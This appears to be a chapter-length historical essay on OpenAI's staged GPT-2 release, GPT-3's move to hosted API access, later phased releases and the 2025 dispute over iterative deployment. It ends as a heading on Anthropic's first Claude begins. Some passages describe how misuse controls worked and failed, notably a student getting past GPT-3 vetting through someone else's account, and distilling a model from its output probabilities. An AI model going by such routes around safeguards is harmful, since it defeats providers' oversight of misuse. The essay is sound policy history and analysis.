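The argument over GPT-2 began on the day of the announcement, months before anybody had a copy to publish. OpenAI had emailed the details in advance to selected reporters, who agreed not to publish before a set time. As The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* explained, this kind of embargo is routine, and it accounts for the burst of stories on 14 February.

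Most researchers heard the news when the public did. Five days later Matt Gardner, who works on natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. OpenAI had shown drafts of the announcement to a few academics, including Ryan Calo and Allan Dafoe, but they study law and governance, and commenting on a draft is different from testing a model. Gardner's complaint on behalf of his field therefore seems fair.

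### "Too dangerous to release"

Wired called its story "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and a columnist in the Guardian told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. People have used the phrase "too dangerous to release" about GPT-2 ever since, usually attributing it to OpenAI.

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it was holding back the larger models because it was concerned that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It did not call GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and it admitted in the same passage that the decision might be wrong. According to The Next Web, OpenAI later said it had not meant to give journalists the impression that it knew GPT-2 was dangerous. It said it could not be sure the model was safe, and that its concern was with text generators in general. Staff may have spoken more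 strongly to reporters.

Headline writers presented OpenAI's worry that GPT-2 might be dangerous as a finding that it was. OpenAI had made this easy, because anyone who hears that a lab is withholding a model for fear of misuse will reasonably conclude that the lab thinks it is dangerous. The Next Web also blamed OpenAI's email to journalists, which was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing models in general, and thought OpenAI should have kept the two stories apart.

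The press kept using the phrase "too dangerous to release" after it had been corrected. The Next Web put it in a headline about the full model in November 2019, although it had complained earlier that year that the claim was untrue. In 2026 The Decoder put the phrase in quotation marks as OpenAI's own declaration.

### How big an advance it was

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor, expressed the specialists' irritation within days, in a blog essay that Zeus News reproduces. He thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work, a step he would have expected within a month or two from any of tens of strong NLP groups. He had considered machine-written text a danger since 2015, when he trained a neural network to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he was puzzled by the decision to withhold something that the rest of the field was about to produce anyway.

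Others were less polite. One researcher, whom Shevlane quotes without naming, noted that GPT-2's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record and added, "So it's dangerous now."

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered this in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient. He pointed to LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can follow a long text by having it predict a passage's last word. The best earlier perplexity was 99, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and he put humans at between 1 and 2. Models had gone from choosing among roughly a hundred equally likely words to choosing among nine. GPT-2's small gain on Wikipedia text was also more impressive than it looked, because the previous record-holder had trained specifically on that collection and GPT-2 had not. Zelikman acknowledged that between 2 and 9 per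 cent of the Wikipedia material also appeared in GPT-2's training data.

He conceded that the design was hardly new and thought this was the critics' real complaint, since most of the improvement came from more data and computing power. But he thought it was valuable to see what extra resources could do by themselves, especially as the results showed no sign of levelling off. GPT-3's results supported his view the following year.

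Specialists also disputed the quality of GPT-2's prose. Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang wrote in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that a prompt about English-speaking unicorns is forgiving because nonsense fits in with it. He thought none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse. Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's first author, then told him he had linked to the wrong page of samples. Zhang published a correction conceding that the unselected samples were much closer to the hand-picked ones than he had written, but he did not change his conclusion.

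Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thought the academics were addressing a question that interested nobody outside their field. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published the day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. He had helped develop some of the methods behind such models and had been warning about their misuse for some time, but the wider community paid attention only after OpenAI showed what the models could do.

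Both camps described the same model accurately, because a small step in method can still make machine-written text good enough to use. Shevlane adds that the field's way of sharing credit makes such steps hard to see coming. Most of the credit for a paper goes to its first and last authors, so large teams have little reason to spend years on one big project, and progress arrives in many small papers. A dangerous ability can build up across them without any one paper being an obvious one to hold back.

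### The publicity charge

Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, led the more serious criticism on Twitter. According to Lipton, she accused OpenAI of using claims of danger as clickbait for the media. The Next Web paraphrased her as saying she worried less about fake news written by AI than about fake news about AI. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies.

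Lipton's evidence for the charge was circumstantial. Because the big stories had appeared alongside OpenAI's blog post, he thought OpenAI had probably planned the coverage. He also thought it had a habit of using its blog to attract attention to immature work, often by playing up safety. His example was a New York Times story about the finding that an AI system given the wrong objective learns the wrong behaviour, which he considered unsurprising. He noted that Clark had been OpenAI's communications manager before becoming its policy director. But he found it plausible that the staff had read the model's fake articles and been genuinely alarmed, and thought there might be some truth on both sides.

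Clark replied to Anandkumar that the concern was impersonation and fabricated news. In another tweet he said that part of the idea was to have this conversation, so that people could work out who should assess such risks and how.

The charge combines two claims. The first, that OpenAI wanted press attention, is documented, since Clark said as much on the 80,000 Hours podcast on the day. The second, that the danger was a pretext, is an inference. One fact that suggests it is that OpenAI was about to set up a company that could take investors' money, and Shevlane found that onlookers assumed the alarm was meant to attract them. The evidence against it comes from "Cameron", the senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane interviewed, who recalled that some people advised against releasing the model before the midterm elections of November 2018, though Cameron was defending OpenAI's own decision. OpenAI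 could have been both sincerely worried and pleased with the coverage, and nothing on record shows how much each mattered. Critics made similar accusations in 2026, when Anthropic withheld a model.

Shevlane thinks OpenAI would have had trouble however it had worded the announcement. To justify withholding a model, a laboratory has to say that the model can do something new, and academics hear that as a claim for scientific credit. University researchers already resented how well company laboratories marketed their papers. Many also feared that exaggerated reports would lead to public disappointment and a loss of funding, as they had before. One researcher compared overstating progress to running up credit card debt that the whole industry would have to repay. Researchers usually told the public that AI was less capable than it seemed, whereas OpenAI had said it was advancing fast enough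 to be a risk.

The two sides met on 25 February, when Anandkumar and two other researchers, Robert Munro and Stephen Merity, discussed the release with Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI (Charrington, 2019, *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*). The Next Web found the discussion calm and rational but doubted that people who had seen the headlines would ever watch it.

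### Whether it kept the model from defenders

Catherine Olsson, a former OpenAI employee, asked on Twitter whether anyone had seen a compelling case against withholding the model. Howard had not, so he tried to write one, although he was undecided. He expected the most serious misuse to come from a foreign government with $100,000 or so to spend on disinformation. Such a government could train its own model, he argued, and withholding GPT-2 would mainly stop small organisations from using one. The only practical defence he saw was to use the same tools to identify and push back against disinformation. He thought a large community like the one that built Wikipedia would do that best.

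Zhang argued that society has to restrict access to nuclear weapons because they kill people whether or not they understand them, but that a technology that deceives people loses most of its power once they know about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas thirty years of Photoshop have made people suspicious of them. Zhang expected people to become suspicious of text in the same way if knowledge of the technology spread widely, and he thought open models would spread it better than a research blog that only specialists read. He also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy, which would slow research and make results harder to check.

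Zelikman didn't think the comparison held. He argued that people usually use photographs to support what they are saying, but use language to say it, and that knowing fake comments exist doesn't help anyone identify them. He was most worried about astroturfing, which means faking popular support. During the American dispute over net neutrality, somebody had flooded the regulator with supportive comments that were recognizable as fake because their wording was almost identical. A language model could write each one differently. This was a better example of a threat than the fake news stories in OpenAI's announcement, because GPT-2's tendency to become incoherent hardly matters in a comment two sentences long.

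He also went through the ways in which websites might adapt, and liked none of them:

- They could verify every user, but Twitter had then verified about 0.1 per cent, and people could still sell their accounts.
- People could read only those they trust, which would make echo chambers worse and be useless on a public forum.
- Sites could require longer, more complicated posts, until the models learned to write those too.

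A researcher whom Shevlane calls "Samwell" rejected the idea that access produces defences. He said that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have led to great defences against nuclear weapons, and he called the argument motivated reasoning. Shevlane asked Rowan Zellers, who had led the Grover project, why releasing 1,000 machine guns along with 1,000 bulletproof vests would be dangerous if releasing Grover with its detector was not. Zellers agreed about the guns but said that researchers, at least, should be able to study them. As Shevlane says, this assumes that something inside the gun points to a defence.

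OpenAI's position was weakest against a narrower complaint, that it had denied researchers adequate access. The University of Washington group had asked for access to GPT-2 before building Grover. Zellers recalled that OpenAI offered a demonstration of the second- or third-largest model, without the weights or any way to change how it chose its words, which made the research they had in mind impossible. The Brown students who made OpenGPT-2 had also wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it. By restricting researchers' access, OpenAI therefore helped produce the copies that undercut its attempt to limit public access. OpenAI also needed more research itself. "Cameron" told Shevlane about being alarmed in April 2019 when a colleague pointed out how far the policy team was from having enough research to make good decisions.

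### Whose job it was to prevent misuse

Many of the researchers Shevlane interviewed between 2019 and 2021 objected to the idea that a laboratory should manage the social effects of its work at all. "Heydan", the most senior researcher at a large company laboratory, couldn't imagine building a model that was harmful overall, because he thought knowledge was good on balance. "Frankie", an American researcher, said the answer to misuse was to stop the use, and only policy could do that. "Noel", a professor who also worked for a large technology company, said even a pen could be used to stab someone in the eye, and the kind of society a technology entered was what mattered.

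In a paper accompanying their model CTRL, researchers at Salesforce argued that later users adapt a large model so much that its original makers are the wrong people to govern it. They also argued that scientists can't be expected to step outside the momentum of their own work.

Shevlane finds this reasoning too convenient. He argues that a paper about a model is knowledge, but the weights are closer to a machine, because someone can download them and generate propaganda without understanding how they work. He also thinks the second half of the Salesforce argument is circular, because researchers who say they cannot hold back are using that claim to excuse themselves from trying.

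The Salesforce paper put the cost of training GPT-2 at $250,000, several times other estimates, and the cost of adapting Google's similar model BERT to a question-answering task at $3. Salesforce took this as evidence of how quickly a model escapes its maker's control. "Robin", from OpenAI's policy team, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts about cost, that a laboratory has the most influence before it publishes the weights and almost none afterwards.

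Zelikman agreed with the critics that the field could not regulate itself and that governments would have to act. He thought this was a reason to withhold the model, because doing so gave lawmakers some time and something concrete to discuss. Misuse is largely a matter for governments, as the critics said, but in February 2019 no government had rules for text generators, so leaving it to them meant in practice that nobody would do anything for a while.

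### Whether withholding could work

The last common objection was that others would soon copy the model. One professor tweeted that "the Pandora's Box is open". Howard did the sums. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. A rented server with eight of them cost $7.34 an hour:

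10 servers × $7.34 × about 720 hours ≈ $53,000.

He rounded this to $50,000 and doubled it to allow for mistakes. Someone willing to train for ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for around $20,000. He guessed that a successful copy would take at least a couple of months. His estimate for a single run matches what the Brown students later reported. The first serious copy took a little longer than he guessed, at more than three months.

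A reader of Lipton's essay pointed out that OpenAI had already conceded all this and claimed only to be buying time for discussion. Lipton replied that trying to address a problem is not the same as answering it convincingly. He still thought withholding this model achieved nothing and that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for a serious conversation about misuse.

This objection is hard to reconcile with the complaint about defenders. If anyone could copy GPT-2 easily, researchers weren't missing much, and if its absence hampered them, it must have hampered some attackers too. Howard's version avoids the contradiction because he thought $100,000 would be a small obstacle to a foreign power but a large one to a volunteer.

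Howard still saw some value in a delay. The "zero-day" in his title is a computer-security term for an attack that nobody has had time to prepare for, and he didn't want to help make such surprises acceptable in AI. He ended by saying that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

### Those who backed OpenAI

OpenAI had more support than the first week of tweets suggested, though some of it came from people connected to the project. Peter Eckersley, director of research at the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, told MIT Technology Review in August that the staged release had been a useful experiment, and that the debates around it had shown how many details have to be right when deciding what to publish. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers who studied misuse had also accepted OpenAI's terms, which suggests they approved, but they were OpenAI's partners.

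People concerned about much stronger future systems cared less about whether GPT-2 itself was harmful. Buck Shlegeris's call to Connor Leahy is the clearest example. Zelikman, who had usually favoured open release, made the same argument in print. He wanted the field to debate release over a model with limited consequences so that it would have expectations and guidelines ready for harder cases. He even defended the lack of a release date, arguing that a promise to publish once there were better laws would have sounded like a threat. Zhang, on the other side, would have accepted a short delay for a particularly risky model if OpenAI had committed to a date. Their positions were therefore closer than the titles of their articles suggest, and the staged release that OpenAI adopted in May fell somewhere between them.

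Others supported the decision but not the way OpenAI announced it. One researcher tweeted that OpenAI was right to hold back the model but had explained its reasons badly and to the wrong audience, the media. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, where part of the Grover team worked, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not very useful because the model was so easy to copy, but she thought it might set a precedent.

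Opinions differed inside OpenAI too. Zelikman quotes Nick Cammarata, who worked there on understanding neural networks, as saying he was sad about the tinkerers who could have built applications or start-ups on GPT-2. Cammarata still thought OpenAI had acted responsibly so far.

### Clark before Congress

In June 2019 Clark testified to the US Congress. According to The Decoder, he said that people still had limited control over what a language model wrote, but that research by the wider scientific community would improve this. He described staged release as a new prototype for responsible norms.

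Salesforce's CTRL bore out the forecast about three months later. The forecast also explains why Clark talked about norms, since one laboratory's restraint achieves little if many groups are building models with the same abilities.

"Prototype" was a suitably modest word for the procedure Clark was presenting to legislators. OpenAI was only halfway through the release, and Leahy was deciding that same month whether to publish his own copy. No other laboratory had agreed to follow the procedure, and many researchers had spent the spring ridiculing it. Critics had already accused OpenAI of preferring journalists and politicians to academics, and the testimony can't have changed their minds. But Clark had good reason to testify, because researchers alone could not have dealt with foreign disinformation.

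### What the participants took from it

In August 2019 Clark answered critics by arguing that the field needed precedents. He told MIT Technology Review that if researchers succeeded in building AI with general abilities, they would need a huge number of historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. He said there were none, so OpenAI was creating them. By that standard, even a badly received release was useful as an example.

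OpenAI released GPT-3 much more quietly, publishing the paper in 2020 without a blog post. Cameron told Shevlane that the staff had deliberately made the paper big and dull out of concern about the race towards more general AI. They may also have learned from the Valentine's Day headlines, but that is an inference.

Clark was more direct in his 2024 essay, which the forum post *GPT2 five years on* excerpts at length. He criticised people in AI policy who are so sure of a coming catastrophe that they don't notice how unpopular or unreasonable their proposals seem to others. He warned that they might "equip an army from the present that seeks to fight for its rights". He was writing about regulation, but the description also fits 2019, when a warning about future models turned many of the researchers OpenAI needed into opponents.

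Two issues later, in *Import AI 377*, Clark discussed a voice-cloning system that Microsoft had described but did not plan to release. He expected somebody to use the ability soon anyway, because "just showing that something can be done" sometimes spreads a technology more than the original research does. Howard had said much the same the day after the GPT-2 announcement. If they are right, OpenAI did a good deal to spread the technology in February 2019 just by publishing the unicorn story, whatever it did with the weights.

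In the same issue Clark explained why he so often admits confusion about policy in public. He finds it hard to be confident about most things, and he is reacting against people in AI policy who make overconfident claims about matters they haven't thought through. The habit is sensible, but OpenAI had plainly said in its GPT-2 announcement that it might be wrong, and the headlines left that out.

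## GPT-3 and the change from publishing weights to hosted access

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the full GPT-2. Five of Anthropic's seven founders were among the paper's 31 authors, and GPT-3 was the last major model they worked on before leaving OpenAI. OpenAI did not publish the weights and instead sold hosted access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send text to the model and receive a reply.

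GPT-3's design was close to GPT-2's, and most of the improvement came from scale. Users could often get GPT-3 to do a task by describing it or typing a few examples, whereas good results had usually required fine-tuning. Someone who wanted French translations could write "sea otter" with its French equivalent, then "cheese", and hope that the model would continue with "fromage". Shevlane argues that prompting suited hosted access, because people who can adapt a model just by writing to it have less need for their own copy.

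GPT-3 was also the more worrying model by the standards OpenAI had used in 2019. Brown and colleagues found that people trying to tell its news articles from human ones guessed right only about 52 per cent of the time.

### A dull paper and a popular product

"Cameron", Shevlane's senior source at OpenAI, said that GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out because OpenAI had delayed it. Cameron is the only source for the delay. Staff were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind. People who worry about AGI commonly fear that laboratories will build it before anyone knows how to make it safe, and an impressive paper could speed up the race to build it. This motive was different from the one OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-2. Cameron didn't think the delay achieved much, since a few months "doesn't really count", and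 remembered it as a tense time because another laboratory might have published first.

The GPT-3 paper appeared in late May 2020, and its authors announced it only on Twitter. It was full of graphs and analysis from several disciplines and discussed the model's weaknesses at length. It gave little prominence to samples of the model's writing, so journalists had no equivalent of GPT-2's unicorn story to quote.

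The API undid this within two months. According to Cameron, it began around January 2020 as an internal research tool. Staff could already talk to GPT-2 through a chatbot on Slack, and had noticed that they learned more about a model when more colleagues used it. Soon people thought the tool might be good enough to sell. Cameron also mentioned the agreement with Microsoft, which gave OpenAI some incentive to make money and to show its investor that it could.

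OpenAI announced the API on 11 June as a two-month private beta, free to selected customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by contrasting OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold a text generator with its decision to sell the successor. Early users posted what they had made with the API, and the most widely shared posts showed GPT-3 writing working software. In about 63,000 tweets that Shevlane collected from mid-July, mentions of GPT-3 rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. Google searches peaked the same week.

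Specialists had been able to read about GPT-3 for nearly two months by then. A simple interface mattered at least as much as the model behind it, as Clark later argued about misuse. Shevlane also noticed that the researchers who built GPT-3 hoped to avoid attention, while the commercial side of OpenAI needed publicity to sell it. In September, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications for the API (OpenAI, 2020).

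### OpenAI's reasons for hosting the model

In its launch FAQ, OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, the models were so large that few organisations could have run them, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily through an API. OpenAI quoted the arguments about money and misuse in a 2024 comment to the US government on open weights.

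Hosted access was very different from OpenAI's founding idea. In 2015, Elon Musk and Sam Altman told an interviewer that they wanted AI to be freely available to everyone. When the interviewer asked whether that would help a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that many AIs in many hands would keep the occasional bad actor in check. Shevlane suggests that staff turnover and worry about the Chinese state's use of AI may explain the change, but he doesn't claim to know.

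Concern about misuse can't be the whole explanation either. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and the smallest had 125 million parameters, about as many as the small GPT-2 that OpenAI had published the day it announced the model. By its 2019 reasoning, OpenAI could have released the small versions of GPT-3 first and worked upwards. It didn't release even the small ones, perhaps for commercial reasons or because nobody saw much use for them.

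### How OpenAI controlled use

During the GPT-2 release, OpenAI had to publish or withhold each model as a whole. Miles Brundage wrote in his doctoral thesis that this was a dilemma because the same model served artists, businesses, scientists and people with bad intentions. Publishing a smaller model limited harmless uses along with harmful ones. With an API, as Shevlane explains, OpenAI could allow one application of a model and refuse another.

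Much of what he describes dates from 2021 and early 2022, after the future Anthropic founders had left, though the main controls were part of the plan from the start. Developers had to get approval before launching an application. OpenAI's rules excluded political content, automated posting on social media, and uses in sensitive settings such as psychiatry. The company could ask for changes, such as requiring users to log in. Its staff sometimes got test accounts from developers and tried to misuse the applications.

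OpenAI also scanned the text going into and out of the model. By March 2021 GPT-3 was writing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Checking all of it by hand would have taken more than 37,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. OpenAI built classifiers instead, including one that recognised political text, in case somebody was using GPT-3 to write propaganda for an American presidential election.

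Hosting GPT-3 let OpenAI cut off users if it found abuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes the launch post, in which OpenAI promised to end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who worked at OpenAI, added rate limits to the list of controls. These cap how much text one user can generate, which directly addresses the danger of scale that Brundage had stressed in 2019. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that hosting reduces transparency and concentrates power, because the provider decides which uses to allow.

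Hosted access also benefited outside researchers. API users could control how the model chose its words, which OpenAI had not let the Grover team do with GPT-2. They could also compare different sizes of GPT-3 and see the five most likely next words with their probabilities, all without OpenAI giving them the weights. But they still couldn't examine the model's internal workings, and OpenAI decided who got access.

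The limit of five was probably meant to prevent theft. Someone can train a new model on an existing model's output, and this works better with the full list of probabilities than with finished text, because the list covers every continuation the model could have produced. "Robin", from OpenAI's policy team, thought only one of the largest customers could steal GPT-3 this way, and only through large-scale deception of OpenAI.

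### What the controls missed

In the summer of 2020, while OpenAI was still vetting every GPT-3 user, a Berkeley student named Liam Porr got around the controls by having a doctoral student with access run his prompts. For two weeks he published about one of the resulting self-help articles a day, with very light editing and no mention of GPT-3. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr ended the experiment himself.

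Porr told Shevlane that nothing in the text of a self-help article shows that someone is passing it off as human work. OpenAI could see what GPT-3 wrote but not where people put it. Another interviewee thought someone could easily pose as a researcher studying fake news while secretly running a fake-news operation through the same account.

Monitoring worked better when the text itself was the problem. In April 2021 it revealed that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained about privacy and false alarms, such as the filter reacting to "8-year-old laptop".

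In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere met to discuss GPT-3. Jack Clark and three co-authors summarised the meeting in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021). They reported that it was difficult to foresee every use or misuse of such a general model. An approval process helps with this only partly, because it relies on developers to describe their plans honestly.

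Hosting gave OpenAI much better evidence of misuse than it had in 2019, when its staff read public forums for signs of trouble. In 2022, OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that people often misused the API in different ways from the ones the company had feared most. OpenAI had prepared for disinformation campaigns, but it also found people writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. However, OpenAI was now policing its paying customers, so a strict decision about a large customer would cost it money, which had never been true of GPT-2.

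### Why GPT-3 took longer to copy

Like staged release, hosted access works only until somebody publishes an equivalent model, but GPT-3 was much harder to copy than GPT-2 because of its size. Shevlane cites estimates that training it took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, against 2.5 × 10²¹ for GPT-2:

3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 2.5 × 10²¹ = 124.

If one training run of GPT-2 cost about $50,000, GPT-3 would have cost roughly $6 million at the same prices. A student could not have borrowed that much computing power as a favour, and most groups could not have afforded a failed attempt.

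GPT-3 was much harder to run than GPT-2. Its weights fill about 700 gigabytes, compared with six for GPT-2. A single graphics processor could usually hold GPT-2, but GPT-3 has to be split across many machines, which takes skilled engineers. Even somebody who got the weights for free would have needed hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars to run them.

Connor Leahy, who had kept his replication of GPT-2 private, now led an attempt to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. He thought later models could be very dangerous and that researchers with little money needed to study this one first. His group, EleutherAI, began with free chips from Google, but Google could not spare enough. By December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered to let EleutherAI train a model on its machines and give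 the model away. In return, EleutherAI would test the machines and advise CoreWeave on what to buy.

A worldwide chip shortage held up CoreWeave's order. EleutherAI published a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022, but GPT-3 was nearly nine times larger than the second. Meta offered researchers a model of GPT-3's size on request in May 2022, and BigScience, an international research project, let anyone download one that July. A freely downloadable model of the same size therefore took a little over two years to appear, compared with six months for GPT-2. Cameron had expected the wait to be "a year, at best".

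Clark objected that Google's part in this was in effect a release decision it had not admitted making. In March 2021, soon after leaving OpenAI, he wrote in his newsletter that Google publicised its principles for responsible AI while helping others release models with ethical problems, in a way that let it "sidestep accountability". An EleutherAI member replied that the head of Google's programme knew exactly what the group was doing. Clark did favour wider access in some forms, and was also urging governments to pay for academics to train very large models.

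Cohere, in Canada, and AI21 Labs, in Israel, copied OpenAI by selling access to similar models under similar rules. Shevlane found that AI21's terms of use linked the company's name to OpenAI's Charter in many places, evidently by mistake. OpenAI had struggled to persuade others to hold back models in 2019, when they gained nothing by it. With GPT-3, a company could keep its weights private and charge for access, which probably did more to encourage restraint than the argument about norms.

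### Dario Amodei's position

The clearest evidence about Amodei concerns GPT-3's size. Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that OpenAI had already built a modestly larger GPT-2 by April 2019, and that Amodei was not interested in modest growth. Microsoft was about to supply ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips, and he wanted to use all of them at once for a single model. Many colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued that growing the model gradually would be more scientific and predictable. Sutskever, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, each had his own reasons for supporting Amodei, who got his way.

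This account of the argument rests on Hao's reporting. If it is right, Amodei was cautious about releasing models but not about developing them. OpenAI had published GPT-2 one size at a time. For GPT-3, Amodei chose to increase the model's size more than a hundredfold in one step, consistent with his argument for building fast and releasing later.

The API reduced that lead because, although it kept the weights from competitors, it showed them what a model this large could do. Hao reports that the launch surprised researchers at Google, persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models and led researchers at Facebook to ask for more too. Someone who wanted to build quickly and release slowly had reason to dislike the launch, but that doesn't show that Amodei did.

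He left OpenAI about six months later, along with several safety researchers. Shevlane notes that they had not publicly criticised the company when he was writing, and that many onlookers assumed they had left over its commercial incentives, usually citing the API. OpenAI's farewell seemed to support that reading, since it predicted that their new project would focus less on products. But in November 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was untrue that he left because he disliked commercialisation. He said that he had taken part in commercialising GPT-3 himself, and that the question was how to do it.

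By then Amodei ran a company that sold access to its own models through an API, so he had good reason to play down any earlier objection to selling one. But his account fits the record better than the popular version. He was a senior author of the GPT-3 paper, he had pushed for the model, and hosted access gave OpenAI the control over misuse that it had lacked with GPT-2. He may well have wanted a slower or more restricted launch, but that would be a disagreement about pace and trust in the leadership rather than opposition to releasing models through an API.

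### Phased releases after the founders left

OpenAI went on releasing models in stages without them:

| Model | What OpenAI held back at first | How it widened access |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, which matches images with descriptions (January 2021) | Weights of the larger versions | Published larger versions in steps until April 2022 |
| DALL-E 2, an image generator (April 2022) | Use by the general public | Chosen users first, then up to a million people from a waiting list from July, then anyone who signed up from September |
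| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Image input, and API access for most developers | Image input with one partner first; API access from a waiting list, then for all paying developers in July |

OpenAI released CLIP the way it had released GPT-2 in 2019, publishing weights from small to large, and again called this a "staged release". For DALL-E 2 it gave more and more people access to the same model, which is easier to reverse than publishing weights. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before the launch. It published less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-2, withholding even the number of parameters, and cited both competition and safety as reasons.

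The Decoder writes that gradual release never caught on and that the industry chose to add safeguards and then release its models. That is true of publishing weights in order of model size, which few laboratories repeated for language models, but less true of gradual access. This kind of caution at OpenAI did not depend on the people who left for Anthropic, so it is hard to treat the GPT-2 release as a sign of something distinctive about them.

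In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2. It released two gpt-oss models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, on the same day under a licence that allows commercial use. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, saying that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. The tests were stricter than any OpenAI did with GPT-2. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety rules.

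This fixed a weakness of the 2019 procedure, which had no published threshold for stopping, although OpenAI still set the threshold and judged the result. OpenAI also repeated an argument from May 2019 when it found that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with other companies' open models.

### The 2025 argument over what GPT-2 had been

In March 2025, five months before gpt-oss, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* offered a new explanation of the GPT-2 decision. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, existing systems were useful mainly for practice, and a laboratory should treat them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now believed that progress was continuous, so the way to make the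 next system safe was to release the current one and learn from it, a policy it called iterative deployment.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Brundage's objections on X. Brundage wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time, and that "none of it" depended on expecting a sudden jump. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep shipping unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

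Nolan summarises OpenAI as having essentially conceded that its old critics were right. OpenAI's own wording is milder. It says its caution was large compared with GPT-2's apparent power, but not that the fear of misuse was mistaken. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version of OpenAI's post in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The post now says "outsized" and that OpenAI "initially" didn't release it. If Mowshowitz quoted an earlier version, OpenAI softened the passage and corrected an error, because it released the whole model within nine months.

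Brundage is right that OpenAI was practicing iterative deployment from May to November 2019, since staged release, as OpenAI defined it that May, is essentially the same practice under a different name. His claim is weaker for February, when OpenAI had not yet promised any further releases.

Mowshowitz sides with him, arguing that iterative deployment is meant to test whether a model is harmless while you can still turn it off, and that OpenAI did this with GPT-2. But OpenAI could not turn off any version of GPT-2 it had published. It gained the ability to withdraw a model when it released GPT-3 through an API, and this is the largest difference between the 2019 release and its current policy.

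OpenAI's explanation also has some support. Cameron's idea of GPT-2 as a rehearsal is close to what OpenAI means by practising, and Cameron elsewhere described "discontinuous jumps in capability" as moments when the future arrives early. But a rehearsal also makes sense under steady progress, and Cameron's stated reason for holding one was that progress was fast and getting faster.

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. OpenAI's history fits poorly with the continuous view. Its language models grew from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to 175 billion in May 2020, and the public saw no models of intermediate size in the meantime.

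In his 2024 essay, Clark agrees with OpenAI that the staff were too worried about GPT-2. But he remembers them being alarmed by a steady rise in performance, and extrapolating from a smooth trend is the opposite of the reasoning OpenAI attributed to them in 2025.

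## What the same people withheld at Anthropic

Anthropic has held back one of its models at least twice. In 2022 it kept the first version of Claude from the public, and in April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. These decisions are better evidence of the founders' approach than OpenAI's releases after 2020, in which they had no say.

They also show more about Dario Amodei than GPT-2 does, because in 2019 he was one of seven signatories. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he came to see that OpenAI's leaders made the important decisions themselves, including how to release models, and he left because he no longer trusted their sincerity. He now leads Anthropic, and in October 2026 he defended its record with the words that became the headline of Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*.

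### The first Claude

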